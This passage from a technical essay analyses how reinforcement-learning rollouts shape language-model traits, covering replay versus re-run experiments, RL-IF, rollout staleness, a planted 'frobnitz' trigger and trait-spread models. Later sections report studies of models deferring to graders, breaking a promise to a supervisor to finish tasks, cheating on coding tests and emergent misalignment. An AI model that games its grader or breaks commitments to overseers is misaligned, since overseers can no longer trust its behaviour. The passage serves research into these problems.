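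Clipping can remove the effect altogether. PPO's usual loss stops rewarding increases in a response's probability once the ratio passes a limit such as 1.2. The ratio in the example above is 2, so the five recorded responses contribute no gradient if their advantages are positive. In a re-run, there would be about ten such responses, and they would contribute because the ratio would start again at 1. In this case, replay understates the nudge's effect on later learning. This problem does not arise at the first update of a round if the nudge is small enough to keep the ratio within the limit.

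In tasks with many steps, a ratio usually covers a single action in a given state. For a language model, the action is a token and the state is the text so far, so the ratio corrects for how often the model continues a given text with that token, but not for how often it writes that text. Furmston and Lever's Hessian has separate terms for the influence of actions on later states. If the advantages keep their recorded values, those terms are exactly what counts as feedback under a per-action ratio.

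The size of the later-state terms depends on the task. Furmston and Lever compared two small mazes in which the policy couldn't tell some positions apart. In one maze, those positions all required the same move, and near the optimum the later-state terms were about 600 times smaller than the rest of the Hessian. In the other, they required different moves, and at the optimum the later-state terms were larger than the rest.

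Multiplying the ratios of all the actions that led to a reward can correct for later states, but the product is very noisy. If a small change makes each token of a 500-token response 1% more likely, the product is about 145. Tang and colleagues limit how many ratios they multiply together, which reduces the noise but leaves an error that grows with the distance between the two policies.

Advantages that depend on the rest of the group cause a different problem. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and replay keeps the recorded value. For large groups in the binary model at 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3. Even with an unclipped ratio, the direct part is then −0.24η and the feedback part is +0.12η. Their sum is −0.12η rather than −0.072η because dividing by the standard deviation changes the average update. In small groups, replay can fail completely. If all 16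 recorded responses are wrong, every advantage stays zero whatever the ratio, even though the altered model might have produced a right answer.

### A term that RL-IF may count twice

The cancellation matters for RL-IF because Liu and colleagues define the PPO loss with an importance ratio, which has the probability under the sampling policy in its denominator. When they derive the sampling matrix B, however, they differentiate only the probability of drawing each rollout and treat the loss on a rollout as independent of the sampling policy. This treatment is correct for a plain policy gradient but omits a term when the loss contains a ratio.

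Liu and colleagues do not work out the consequence, but it is simple for whole responses to fixed prompts with a whole-response ratio, no clipping and no KL penalty. Let

H₁ = E[(r(y) − b) ∇log π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)ᵀ]

The sampling policy affects the update in two ways. Through the probability of drawing each response, it contributes ηH₁, which is RL-IF's B. Through the denominator of the ratio, it contributes −ηH₁, which RL-IF leaves out. The true ∂F/∂φ is therefore zero. Meanwhile, the numerator of the ratio has already put H₁ into the other derivative, so A = I + η∇²J. The recursion with both matrices uses

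A + B = I + η∇²J + ηH₁

and counts H₁ twice.

In the binary model with b = p, this doubles the change per update, from −0.072η to −0.144η at a rate of 90%. Over a rise from 1% to 50%, the full recursion would multiply a nudge by about 638 instead of the correct 25.3. RL-IF-opt, which sets B to zero, would give the correct factor. It is meant to estimate only the direct effect, but here it also estimates the total correctly because the two are equal.

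In tasks with many steps, some real feedback remains in the later states. Liu and colleagues compute B from the score of each action in its recorded state, so B includes only what a per-action ratio already covers and misses this remaining feedback.

Their KL penalty is also measured relative to the sampling policy. In replay, it pulls a nudged model back towards the policy that generated the recorded batch. In a re-run, the nudged model generates the batch and becomes the reference, so the pull disappears at the start of the round. A penalty of strength β therefore adds −ηβG to the direct part and +ηβG to the feedback part, and at the first step of a round RL-IF's B omits the +ηβG term. With β = 5, the setting for one of the simulated robots, each term would have magnitude 0.45η in the binary model at 90%, about six times the size of the total.

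The published comparisons don't settle how much this matters in practice. Scores with and without B were almost equally accurate for two simulated robots. If B mostly repeats a term in A there, this suggests that the term was small over the two rounds tested, but the effect of later states remains unmeasured. In a small navigation task with no KL penalty, keeping B raised the correlation with the effects of actual deletions from 0.461 to 0.687. That result goes against the calculation above, but the 0.461 has a standard error of 0.161. Correlation also doesn't depend on the overall size of the scores, so it wouldn't reveal an error that inflated all of them equally. A better test would restore the omitted term and compare the predicted and measured sizes of the effects.

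Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, found a closely related error in meta-reinforcement learning. Several methods, including DiCE, differentiate through a learner's update by estimating the Hessian of the expected reward, which contains H₁. But the learner computes its update from a stored batch, and the derivative of that update does not contain H₁. The influence of earlier policies on the data belongs in a separate sampling correction. Vuorio and colleagues tuned two learning rates for a simple choice problem from nine starting points. The learning rates settled at the same optimum as a brute-force calculation when the estimates used the separate correction, but drifted away from it when the estimates were based on DiCE.

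The correct estimate also had a variance several orders of magnitude higher than that of the simplest estimate, which covers only one update ahead and leaves out changes in sampling. Larger batches for the learner increased the variance further, because the correction uses the log-probability of the whole batch. Vuorio and colleagues also show that a baseline fitted to earlier batches biases the correction, because the baseline then depends on the data whose influence is being measured.

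### What a direct share has to come with

The total effect does not depend on any of these choices, as long as they leave the average on-policy update unchanged and the batches are large. With small batches, a baseline also changes the sampling noise, which can affect which of several rare habits takes over. Two experimenters who re-run such algorithms from the same checkpoint should otherwise find the same total effect, within the variation between runs. Their direct shares need not agree, so a figure such as "20% direct" has little meaning without the following details:

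- The loss, including the baseline, any constant in the reward, the clipping limits, and whether the importance ratio covers a token or a whole response.
- Whether replay kept the recorded advantages, or kept only the rewards and recalculated the baseline.
- Which policy any KL penalty refers to, and whether that policy stayed as recorded.
- The source of the probabilities in the ratio's denominator.
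- The number of updates per batch, the order of the minibatches, and the treatment of the optimiser's running averages.

The denominator of the probability ratio can determine the split by itself. If replay uses the probabilities stored with the original batch, the ratio imitates fresh sampling as described above. If the script instead recalculates them with the altered model at the start of each round, every ratio starts at 1 and the first update is a plain policy gradient. In the binary model with one update per round and b = p, the direct share, measured when the habit reaches 50%, would then fall from 100% to 4%, even though the recorded text and rewards are the same.

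## Experiments that hold later data fixed or let it change

To measure direct and total effects, an experimenter needs a checkpoint and a full record of the run from that point, including the batches in order, the rewards, the sampling probabilities and the optimiser state. The replay and the re-run start from the same checkpoint with the same change, such as a deleted rollout, and differ only in which model generates the later batches.

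### When the two routes interact

For a tiny change, the feedback effect is the same whether one measures the new data's influence on the altered model or on the original one. For a real deletion, the two measurements can differ because the same batch affects the two models differently. This difference is called the interaction, and measuring it takes one more run, in which the original model trains on the batches that the altered model generated.

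The toy habit model shows how large an interaction can be. Take the earlier intervention that doubles the habit from 1% to 2%, again without a baseline. When the original run reaches 50%, the four combinations of model and batches stand at these rates:

| | Original run's batches | Altered run's batches |
|---|---|---|
| Model that starts at 1% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Model that starts at 2% | 58% | 97.8% |

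The head start raises the rate by 8 percentage points on the original batches but by less than 0.1 on the altered run's batches. Subtracting the 8-point direct effect from the total effect of 48 points gives a feedback effect of 40, but giving the altered run's batches to the original model raises its rate by 48 points. The 8-point gap is the interaction between the head start and the batches, so experimenters who report a feedback effect should also state which run's batches they used to measure the direct effect.

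### Why one deletion takes so many repeats

Liu and colleagues point out that deleting a single record hardly changes the final policy, while random sampling makes re-runs differ considerably. In the toy model with batches of 512 and a step size of 0.1, the time at which the habit reaches 50% varies across re-runs with a standard deviation of about ten updates. Deleting one of the first rollouts that show the habit delays that time by a fifth of an update. To estimate the delay with a standard error half its size, an experimenter would need about 21,000 re-runs with the rollout and as many without it.

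The number of re-runs needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to effect. If the effect is a tenth of the standard deviation between re-runs, about 800 of each kind are enough. Deleting many rollouts together or planting an easily detected trait gives a stronger signal. But deleting a group tests both whether each rollout's score is right and whether the scores add up.

### RL-IF over two rounds

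Liu and colleagues deleted samples in groups for Ant and HalfCheetah, two simulated robots that learn to move. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples each, the number collected in one round. For each subset, they retrained without it 32 times with fresh sampling and averaged the change in validation loss. They then computed the rank correlation between these averages and the summed scores of the samples in each subset.

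They tested single deletions on FrozenLake, a small grid that an agent has to cross without falling into a hole. They estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs and compared those effects with the scores using Pearson correlation. All three tests covered two rounds of training.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
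| RL-IF without the sampling term | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF with the sampling term | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the near-identical scores on the two robots that the sampling effect adds little there. That may well be true over two rounds, but correlations of about 0.2 leave most of the variation unexplained, and the unexplained part would include any feedback effect that both versions miss. A more direct test would delete the same subsets under replay and under re-run, and compare the sizes of the two effects.

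Liu and colleagues ran replay deletions in a separate experiment, over one to five rounds. RL-IF's estimates agreed closely with the measured effects, though the agreement declined slowly as the number of rounds grew. TracIn did well only for a single round. These results support RL-IF's estimates of the direct effect.

The FrozenLake result is the best published evidence that the sampling term can matter, but its large standard error makes that evidence weak. TracIn also scored higher than the version of RL-IF without the sampling term, even though TracIn follows neither route beyond the update itself. This suggests that noise affects the ranking.

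To explain why FrozenLake differs, Liu and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss (Λ), the typical size of the score function (√L) and the learning rate (η). The ratio η√L/Λ was 9.2 × 10⁻³ on FrozenLake, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ on HalfCheetah and 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ on Ant. The ranking of the tasks fits the results, but the ratio exaggerates the differences between them. The sampling matrix B and the curvature part of A are both proportional to η, so η cancels in a comparison of the two. Without η, the ratio is about 360 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant, rather than 18,000 times. The learning rates are also hard to compare because the robот tasks used Adam and FrozenLake used plain gradient steps. A KL penalty adds curvature, and FrozenLake had none, while Ant had the strongest of the six tasks.

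### What the bound says about long runs

The theorem that Liu and colleagues prove for shrinking step sizes limits how much the sampling term can add over H later rounds. If the step size in the nth round is η₀/(Mn), with M gradient steps per round, then

‖C(T) … C(k+1) − A(T) … A(k+1)‖ ≤ (e^α H^α − 1) ‖A(T)‖ … ‖A(k+1)‖

α = G√L η₀ / (1 − η₀Λ)²

As before, A(t) carries a perturbation through a round on recorded data, C(t) also includes the change in sampling, and G bounds the size of any rollout's gradient. When α is small, the factor in front is roughly α(1 + log H), which grows very slowly with H.

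The slow growth comes from the shrinking step size. In the proof, round n can enlarge the gap by a factor of at most 1 + ρₙ, and the schedule keeps ρₙ below α/n, which sums to about α log H over H rounds. At a constant learning rate, ρ is the same in every round and the upper bound becomes (1 + ρ)^H − 1. With ρ = 0.01 and 650 rounds, about as many as in DeepSeek's run, the constant rate allows a sampling contribution of about 640 times the product of the norms of A, compared with 0.08 times that product for the shrinking rate. The constant-rate bound therefore allows the exponential errors that Hu and colleagues warned about, but the actual effect may be far smaller or may even reduce the perturbation.

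Two-round tests can't show whether feedback matters over a long run, because a first-round rollout can affect only one later batch and a second-round rollout can't affect any. In the toy model at a habit rate of 1%, one later round adds feedback about a thousandth the size of the original nudge, which would look negligible in a two-round test. But by the time the habit reaches 50%, almost all of the nudge's effect is feedback. The robot results are therefore good evidence for leaving out the sampling term over a few rounds of similar training, but they tell us very little about a language-model run with hundreds of rounds at a near-constant rate.

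RINSE, a filtering method by Liu and colleagues that applies RL-IF in practice, doesn't fill this gap because it retrains on recorded data. It trains for a few rounds, scores the samples without the sampling term, returns to the starting checkpoint and trains again on the recorded batches minus the worst samples. Deleting samples therefore has only direct effects within each window of rounds. On six control tasks, RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to match standard training. When the 2.7-billion-parameter language model learned to write less toxic text, RINSE was more than three times as fast as standard training. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the benefit levelled off at windows of four or five rounds, and the longest windows, of up to ten, could do slightly worse.

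### A second learner on the same data

In a replay, one model learns from data that another generated. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) studied this with pairs of agents on Atari games. In its "tandem" design, an active agent plays and learns. A passive agent with the same architecture but different initial weights trains on identical batches in the same order, and never chooses an action during training.

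The passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that had been enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75% of states on average across 57 games. Letting the passive agent collect 10–20% of its training data itself helped substantially, and letting it collect half removed the gap.

A second design is closer to a replay because both agents start from the same weights. Ostrovski and colleagues stopped training an agent partway through a run and let it keep playing, while an exact copy trained on the resulting data. The copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the policy it started with. The policy generating the data stayed fixed in this design, whereas a replay of a real run uses batches from a policy that keeps improving.

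These agents use Q-learning, estimating the future reward of each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. If an action is rare in the training data, its estimate can drift upwards until the agent chooses it. Q-learning also computes its training targets partly from its own estimates, which could have amplified the errors. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by giving the passive agent the active agent's targets, but the performance gap between the agents shrank only a little. Performance after the fork also collapsed when the copy learned only to predict observed returns. They conclude that the main cause is faulty generalisation to actions that the data rarely cover. When the passive agent shared all but its final layer with the active one, it performed as well as the active one.

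Policy-gradient training has no step that picks the highest estimate, so the size of the Atari failures is weak evidence of what would happen in language models, though a milder version of the problem may still occur. If an altered model starts to produce a new kind of bad response, a re-run puts examples in the next batch, and their low rewards can correct the model. Replay uses the recorded batches, which contain no such examples, so it may show a lasting direct effect that fresh sampling would have removed. The feedback effect is then negative.

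### Recording and replaying a language-model run

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, applied the tandem idea to language models, mostly with 770 million parameters. In each online run, the policy wrote pairs of responses, a preference model picked the better response in each pair, and the policy trained on those choices for 4,000 updates. The researchers saved the pairs and choices, then trained the same starting model again on them.

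Keeping the original order makes this a replay without an intervention. The training statistics matched the first run to within about 0.1%, although the difference grew slowly and could become visible by the end. The final policies performed similarly. Tang and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to numerical randomness in the hardware, and think a penalty for moving away from the starting model limited it. Because replays vary even without an intervention, an experimenter should check how far apart several of them end up when nothing is deleted before attributing a small difference to a deleted rollout.

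In earlier attempts at the same replay, the learning curves diverged drastically when interruptions in the computing system removed one or two batches, or when the same text was split into different tokens. This resembles a replay deletion in a language model, but Tang and colleagues do not say how large the differences were. Diverging curves also do not establish an effect on a particular trait, because small disturbances can make individual runs differ without shifting the average outcome in any one direction.

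The main experiment shuffled the recording, keeping the same prompts, responses and preferences but changing their order. On three of four tasks, training on the shuffled data was little better than training on an ordinary fixed dataset. On the fourth, a set of chat comparisons, it came close to the online run. A small amount of shuffling did not reduce performance by an amount that Tang and colleagues consider meaningful.

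Because the content is the same, the comparison isolates order. But full shuffling changes two things at once. It increases the distance between each batch and the model that trains on it, and it puts some of the finished model's responses at the start. The result also depends on the loss, since shuffled data matched online training when training imitated the preferred response. In larger models, the gap between online and shuffled training narrowed on two of three tasks.

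### How old can rollouts be?

Many training systems let an older copy of the model generate rollouts while the newest version trains, because waiting for the longest responses leaves hardware idle. Developers have therefore measured how long this delay, or staleness, can be before training gets worse. The delay only postpones feedback, because the next refresh gives the copy all earlier updates. Feedback disappears only if the copy is never refreshed.

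*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared refresh intervals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experiments mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses and can use text from any source. On 500 mathematics problems, the starting model scored 47.4%. Training without refreshes raised the score to 53.7%, and training with refreshes raised it to between 57.2% and 58.9%, even when the refreshes came only every 100 updates. On a test of instruction following, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% without refreshes and to 83.1% with a refresh at every update.

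About half of the improvement on each test occurred without any change in the data source. The rest is a kind of feedback effect, but for the whole run rather than for one rollout. This effect is larger in the toy model with raw rewards, where the habit would reach only 2.8% in the time it otherwise takes to reach 50% if the starting policy wrote every batch. Test accuracy may be less sensitive because the reward favours it directly, so many different datasets can lead to the same score. The reward does not favour one of two equally rewarded habits over the other, so a delay that leaves accuracy unchanged could still change which habit becomes more common. The standard errors that Lanchantin and colleagues give for mathematics, 1.1 to 1.6 points on this test, come from sampling 50 answers per problem and not from repeating the training.

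Tian and colleagues found that their modified form of GRPO gave stable results with even rarer refreshes, one every 512 to 2,048 updates in a run of 4,096. The longest interval allows only two generation phases. Performance fell when they used a single dataset for the whole run.

Standard GRPO has failed at much shorter intervals. *GAC* (2026) reports that it lost substantial accuracy at a staleness of 16 and collapsed completely at 32. With the paper's corrected method, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), accuracy fell for every algorithm as the number of updates per batch of rollouts rose from 4 to 16. The paper's test still accepted 80–95% of the tokens as on-policy, but even at 95%, a 500-token response would contain about 25 rejected tokens.

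Part of the disagreement comes from counting updates without considering their size. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the refresh interval S and a constant learning rate η together. For Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, runs were stable when Sη was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Longer tests of the larger model narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, rising from 32 at 10⁻⁶ to 320 at 10⁻⁷. A run that would collapse later could therefore look stable in a short experiment. Most settings had only one run, but for the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32, the recorded collapse times were the same across three seeds.

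Song and colleagues write the update with separate parameters for the learner and the sampling policy, as in F(ϑ, φ). They divide the error from stale data into a part due to different sampling and a part due to the importance ratio. The two parts can cancel, and they cancel exactly for an unclipped whole-response ratio, but their bound on the error adds the sizes of the parts and so doesn't account for cancellation. Their explanation of collapse requires the error to keep pushing the model in the direction it has recently moved. The experiments are consistent with that explanation but don't measure this effect separately.

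*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school mathematics for 100 updates. GRPO without a correction for stale data ended at 74–78% accuracy when the sampler refreshed every 64 updates, and at 10–28% when it refreshed every 96. Multiplying each token's loss by a capped ratio between the learner's and the sampler's probabilities kept accuracy at 76–79% with a refresh every 96 updates.

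| Study | Training | Interval with little or no loss | Interval with a clear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | DPO | 100 | No refresh |
| Tian and colleagues | Modified GRPO, 4,096 updates | 2,048 | No refresh |
| Pan | Uncorrected GRPO, η = 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 | 96 |
| Song and colleagues | GRPO on Llama, η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 16 |
| Song and colleagues | GRPO on Llama, η = 10⁻⁷ | 16 | 32 |

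The product Sη doesn't give a universal limit either. Pan's uncorrected runs did not collapse at 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, which is 40 times the value at which the Llama runs collapsed. The models, tasks and training code all differed, so a limit from one system is a poor guide to another.

A replay after a small deletion is also much less off-policy than most of these runs. The learner in a replay differs from the policy that generated each batch mainly by the effects of the deletion, while the learner in a stale run differs from the sampling policy by all the updates since the last refresh. Staleness studies are therefore more relevant to interventions that change the model about as much as those updates do, such as removing half of a batch or changing the reward.

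Software errors can distort these experiments, and the same errors could affect replays. Pan's original comparison favoured a new method over the capped-ratio correction for several reasons unrelated to staleness. One baseline used recalculated probabilities in its importance ratio, so clipping never occurred. A separate trainer reused its first batch for 33 updates, although the recorded age of the data looked correct. The capped-ratio method's reward fell to zero with this error but reached 0.70 when each update used a new batch. A replay experiment needs to check the identity of each batch, which would have revealed the problem here.

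Fresh and stale rollouts within one run are also hard to compare because the system does not assign staleness at random. In logs of 365,120 responses, *DORA* (2026) found a pass rate of 58.9% for fresh rollouts and 55.6% for those one update old. The gap came from selection, because harder problems lead to longer responses, which are more likely to finish after an update. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up while a response is being written from the lag while it waits for training. It also uses a common design called Stale-k, which admits only rollouts at most k updates old. A strict limit makes the data fresher but probably also removes more of the long responses to hard problems, so a change in a habit under such a limit could come from the fresher data or from the loss of those responses.

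## Tracing traits in language-model training

Most experiments that control the later data measure accuracy or reward, which training is meant to raise. An unintended trait is harder to trace because no one knows in advance which rollouts caused it. Researchers can address this by planting a trait with a known cause and checking whether attribution methods find that cause.

### A planted trigger

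In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT". Nautiyal first fine-tuned the model on ten examples of the association, so that some rollouts would contain QZXBT, and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with four responses per group. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts were eligible for a bonus of 8, which they received if they contained QZXBT.

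The trait is the share of 20 test prompts containing "frobnitz" that lead the model to write QZXBT. Three runs that differed only in random seed ended at 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7.

The evidence that the boosted rollouts caused the trait comes from similar earlier runs that kept the bonus on throughout training. Retraining without the boosted rollouts lowered the trait by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing an equal number of other rollouts changed nothing. On the first seed, the trait was still about 0.65 without the boosted rollouts, because the fine-tuning had already taught the association.

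This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts contributed to the trait, but it doesn't show whether they did so directly or by changing later rollouts. Nautiyal does not say whether the retrained models generated their own later rollouts, which would measure a total effect, or trained on recorded ones, which would measure a direct effect. Fresh sampling seems more likely, since GRPO normally works that way. The logs of the main runs also store only hashes, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so those runs could not be replayed, though the earlier runs may have kept different records.

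The zeros for random removal are inconclusive. With 20 test prompts, the trait score changes in steps of 0.05, so the test can miss small effects. On the first seed, the unaltered run must have ended at about 1.0, where the score could not rise and a small loss of reinforcement might not show.

The size of the drop also depends on whether advantages are recalculated after the deletion. Suppose all four responses in a group contain QZXBT, two receive the bonus, and their rewards are otherwise equal. GRPO gives the boosted pair advantages of +1 and the other pair −1, so their effects on the trigger's probability roughly cancel. Deleting the boosted pair but keeping the recorded advantages leaves only the negative ones, which train the model to produce the trigger less often. Recalculating the advantages from the remaining pair makes both zero. Nautiyal does not specify which method the retraining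 used, so some of the measured drops could come from training against the trigger.

### What the attribution scores picked up

Nautiyal then tested several gradient-based methods on the main runs, including a version of TracIn and a variant called GAS that compares only the directions of gradients. For each method, the test took as many top-ranked rollouts as there were boosted ones. Of these, 38–42% had received the bonus, compared with about 9% expected by chance.

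However, a ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the trigger, scored 42%, 40% and 39% on the three seeds and beat every targeted method on two of them. In GRPO, a group with identical rewards contributes no gradient, and the bonus creates differences in reward. Steps with boosted rollouts therefore tend to have large gradients, whatever behaviour the bonus favours.

This first test also gave every rollout in a step the same gradient, so no method could distinguish a boosted rollout from the others in that step. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with a non-zero gradient, every method, including a random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance.

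To compare individual rollouts, Nautiyal generated new responses from the step-100 checkpoint and computed a gradient for each. By then, 82–93% of responses contained the trigger, so a response without it had a low probability under the model. As a result, fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, predicted the trigger at least as well as any gradient method. On the third seed, fluency ranked a response with the trigger above one without it 72% of the time, compared with 67% for GAS.

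After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results depended on the seed. A score of 0.5 is chance:

| Seed | Gradient direction (GAS) | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

A second set of responses from the seed-1 checkpoint lowered the direction score from 0.624 to 0.526, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Sampling alone can therefore change whether a method appears to beat chance.

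The gradient of the trigger tokens gave one signal that appeared on all three seeds. Its cosine similarity to a target that Nautiyal built from the trigger in real responses was between 0.11 and 0.30. A target built with the trigger artificially placed at the start of a reply gave cosines near zero or below. Scoring individual tokens may therefore work better than scoring whole responses, at least for a one-word trait.

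None of these methods estimates how a rollout changes later sampling, so the study does not test the split between direct and feedback effects. It does suggest that the split would be hard to estimate from gradients. RL-IF's sampling term uses inner products of gradients much like the scores that were unstable here, so its feedback estimate would have similar errors.

The benchmark is also a poor test of effect size, because it counts every boosted rollout as an equal cause. At step 150 most responses already contained the trigger, so another boosted rollout probably added little. A method that measured total effects perfectly might rank that rollout low and receive a lower score as a result.

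Measuring the effects by retraining would take a lot of compute even for this tiny model. The three final trait rates have a standard deviation of 0.3. If that figure is typical, estimating a total effect of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 72 re-runs with the intervention and 72 without it.

### Why an unplanted trait spreads

When nobody planted a trait, there is no list of rollouts to check a method against. Researchers can still measure how each update changes the trait's frequency. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, do this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that one can read off a response,

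ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here T is the average trait level, s is a response's trait score, and ω is the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 10% of responses show a habit and an update makes each of them 1.1 times as likely. The other responses become about 0.989 times as likely, the covariance of ω and s is 0.01, and the habit rises to 11% of responses.

A trait can spread this way even if the reward does not depend on it, as long as it tends to occur in responses that training reinforces. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the prompt included someone's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate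 test. The sum of the covariances over the run closely matched the measured change.

For a trait like this, the equation is an identity, so the match confirms that the sampled estimates are accurate but does not test a causal theory. Like TracIn's sums, the covariances record how much the trait changed at each update. They don't show how much of a late change depended on earlier updates having made the trait common. The comparison between training runs with different hint accuracies is causal, and because each model generated its own responses, it measures the total effect of hint accuracy over a whole run.

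*Beam Model Technical Report* uses a similar idea to forecast a run. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) starts from the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and models a behaviour's gain in log-weight per batch as

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a learning constant for the training method. The report compares predicted and realised reward gains across 318 runs, and finds that prevalence and selective advantage together predict the outcome better than prevalence alone. The factor π produces the same slow start for rare traits as in the toy habit model. In principle the formula could also separate the two effects of a nudge. Keeping π and Ā at their recorded values would approximate a replay, and letting both respond would approximate a re-run. Comparing forecasts with ordinary runs tests only the second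 of these.

The advantage can change as the policy moves. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how traits pass from a judge model to the model it scores. In one experiment with numbers, training moved the policy towards small values, lowering the average from 9.5 to between 3 and 6. In that range, the judge's scores no longer favoured the trait. This reversal is a feedback effect that works against the trait, and a forecast based on the starting policy would miss it.

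Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test competing explanations. It predicts that, at a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

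*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for it to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The toy habit model shows where such a line could come from. A rare habit takes a time roughly proportional to 1/p to become common, where p is its starting rate. If training is spread over K environments, a strategy that works in only one of them gets 1/K of the updates and takes K times as long. A general strategy is reinforced in every environment, so it becomes common first if its starting rate is more than 1/K of the specialised strategy's rate. With 100 environments and specialised strategies that start at 1%, a general strategy could start at just over 0.01% and still become common first.

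This argument depends on the feedback loop, because each strategy is reinforced often only after earlier reinforcement has made it common. To test the prediction, one could train the same model on narrow and varied mixtures with equal computation. That would measure the total effect of the mixture, but finding out how much of the effect depends on the loop would require a matching set of replays.

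### Deference to the grader over a run

Some traits are hard to see in any single rollout. A model might complete a task because its users want it done or because it expects the grader to reward it, and the response could be the same in both cases. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these motives by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows.

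Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities, with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% after reading that it rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

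The fine-tuning intervenes on beliefs, so it gives causal evidence about how much each checkpoint defers to the grader, but it doesn't intervene on the reinforcement learning data. The increase in deference between checkpoints is an observation from a single run, although Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it. The trend would look the same whether rollouts throughout the run each added a little deference or an early shift grew through later sampling.

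To separate those possibilities, an experimenter would need to decide which rollouts to remove, then do a replay and a re-run from an early checkpoint. On evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts. A filter could search for such reasoning, but it would miss rollouts in which the model acted on the same belief without writing it down.

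A separate comparison comes closer to an intervention on training. It compares two open models with versions that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These differences measure the total effect of the additional training on deference, but they don't show which rollouts or routes produced it.

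### The same reward from different starting points

Emergent misalignment is the spread of harmful behaviour from narrow training to unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can cause it when the grader rewards incorrect answers. The effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training. The paper's hypothesis is that the starting model matters more in on-policy training than in supervised fine-tuning.

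The feedback loop is a plausible reason why the starting model affects which traits are learned, since that model generates the first batches and so determines which behaviours can be reinforced. But a different starting model also learns differently from the same text. Comparing complete on-policy runs from two starting models therefore measures the total of both effects.

Nautiyal, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) showed that reinforcement learning can amplify emergent misalignment even when the rewards look harmless, but GRPO needed a supervised warm-up of about 100 examples to learn the behaviour. The need for a warm-up fits the account of rare traits in the toy model, but it doesn't establish how much of the later amplification came through changed sampling, because the warm-up changes the learner as well as its first rollouts.

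Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also emphasises the starting point, using a toy model in which already common behaviours gain the most. Having one model write the data and another learn from it separates the starting model's two roles. Researchers have done this while explaining why random rewards can improve a model.

### Rewards that carry no information

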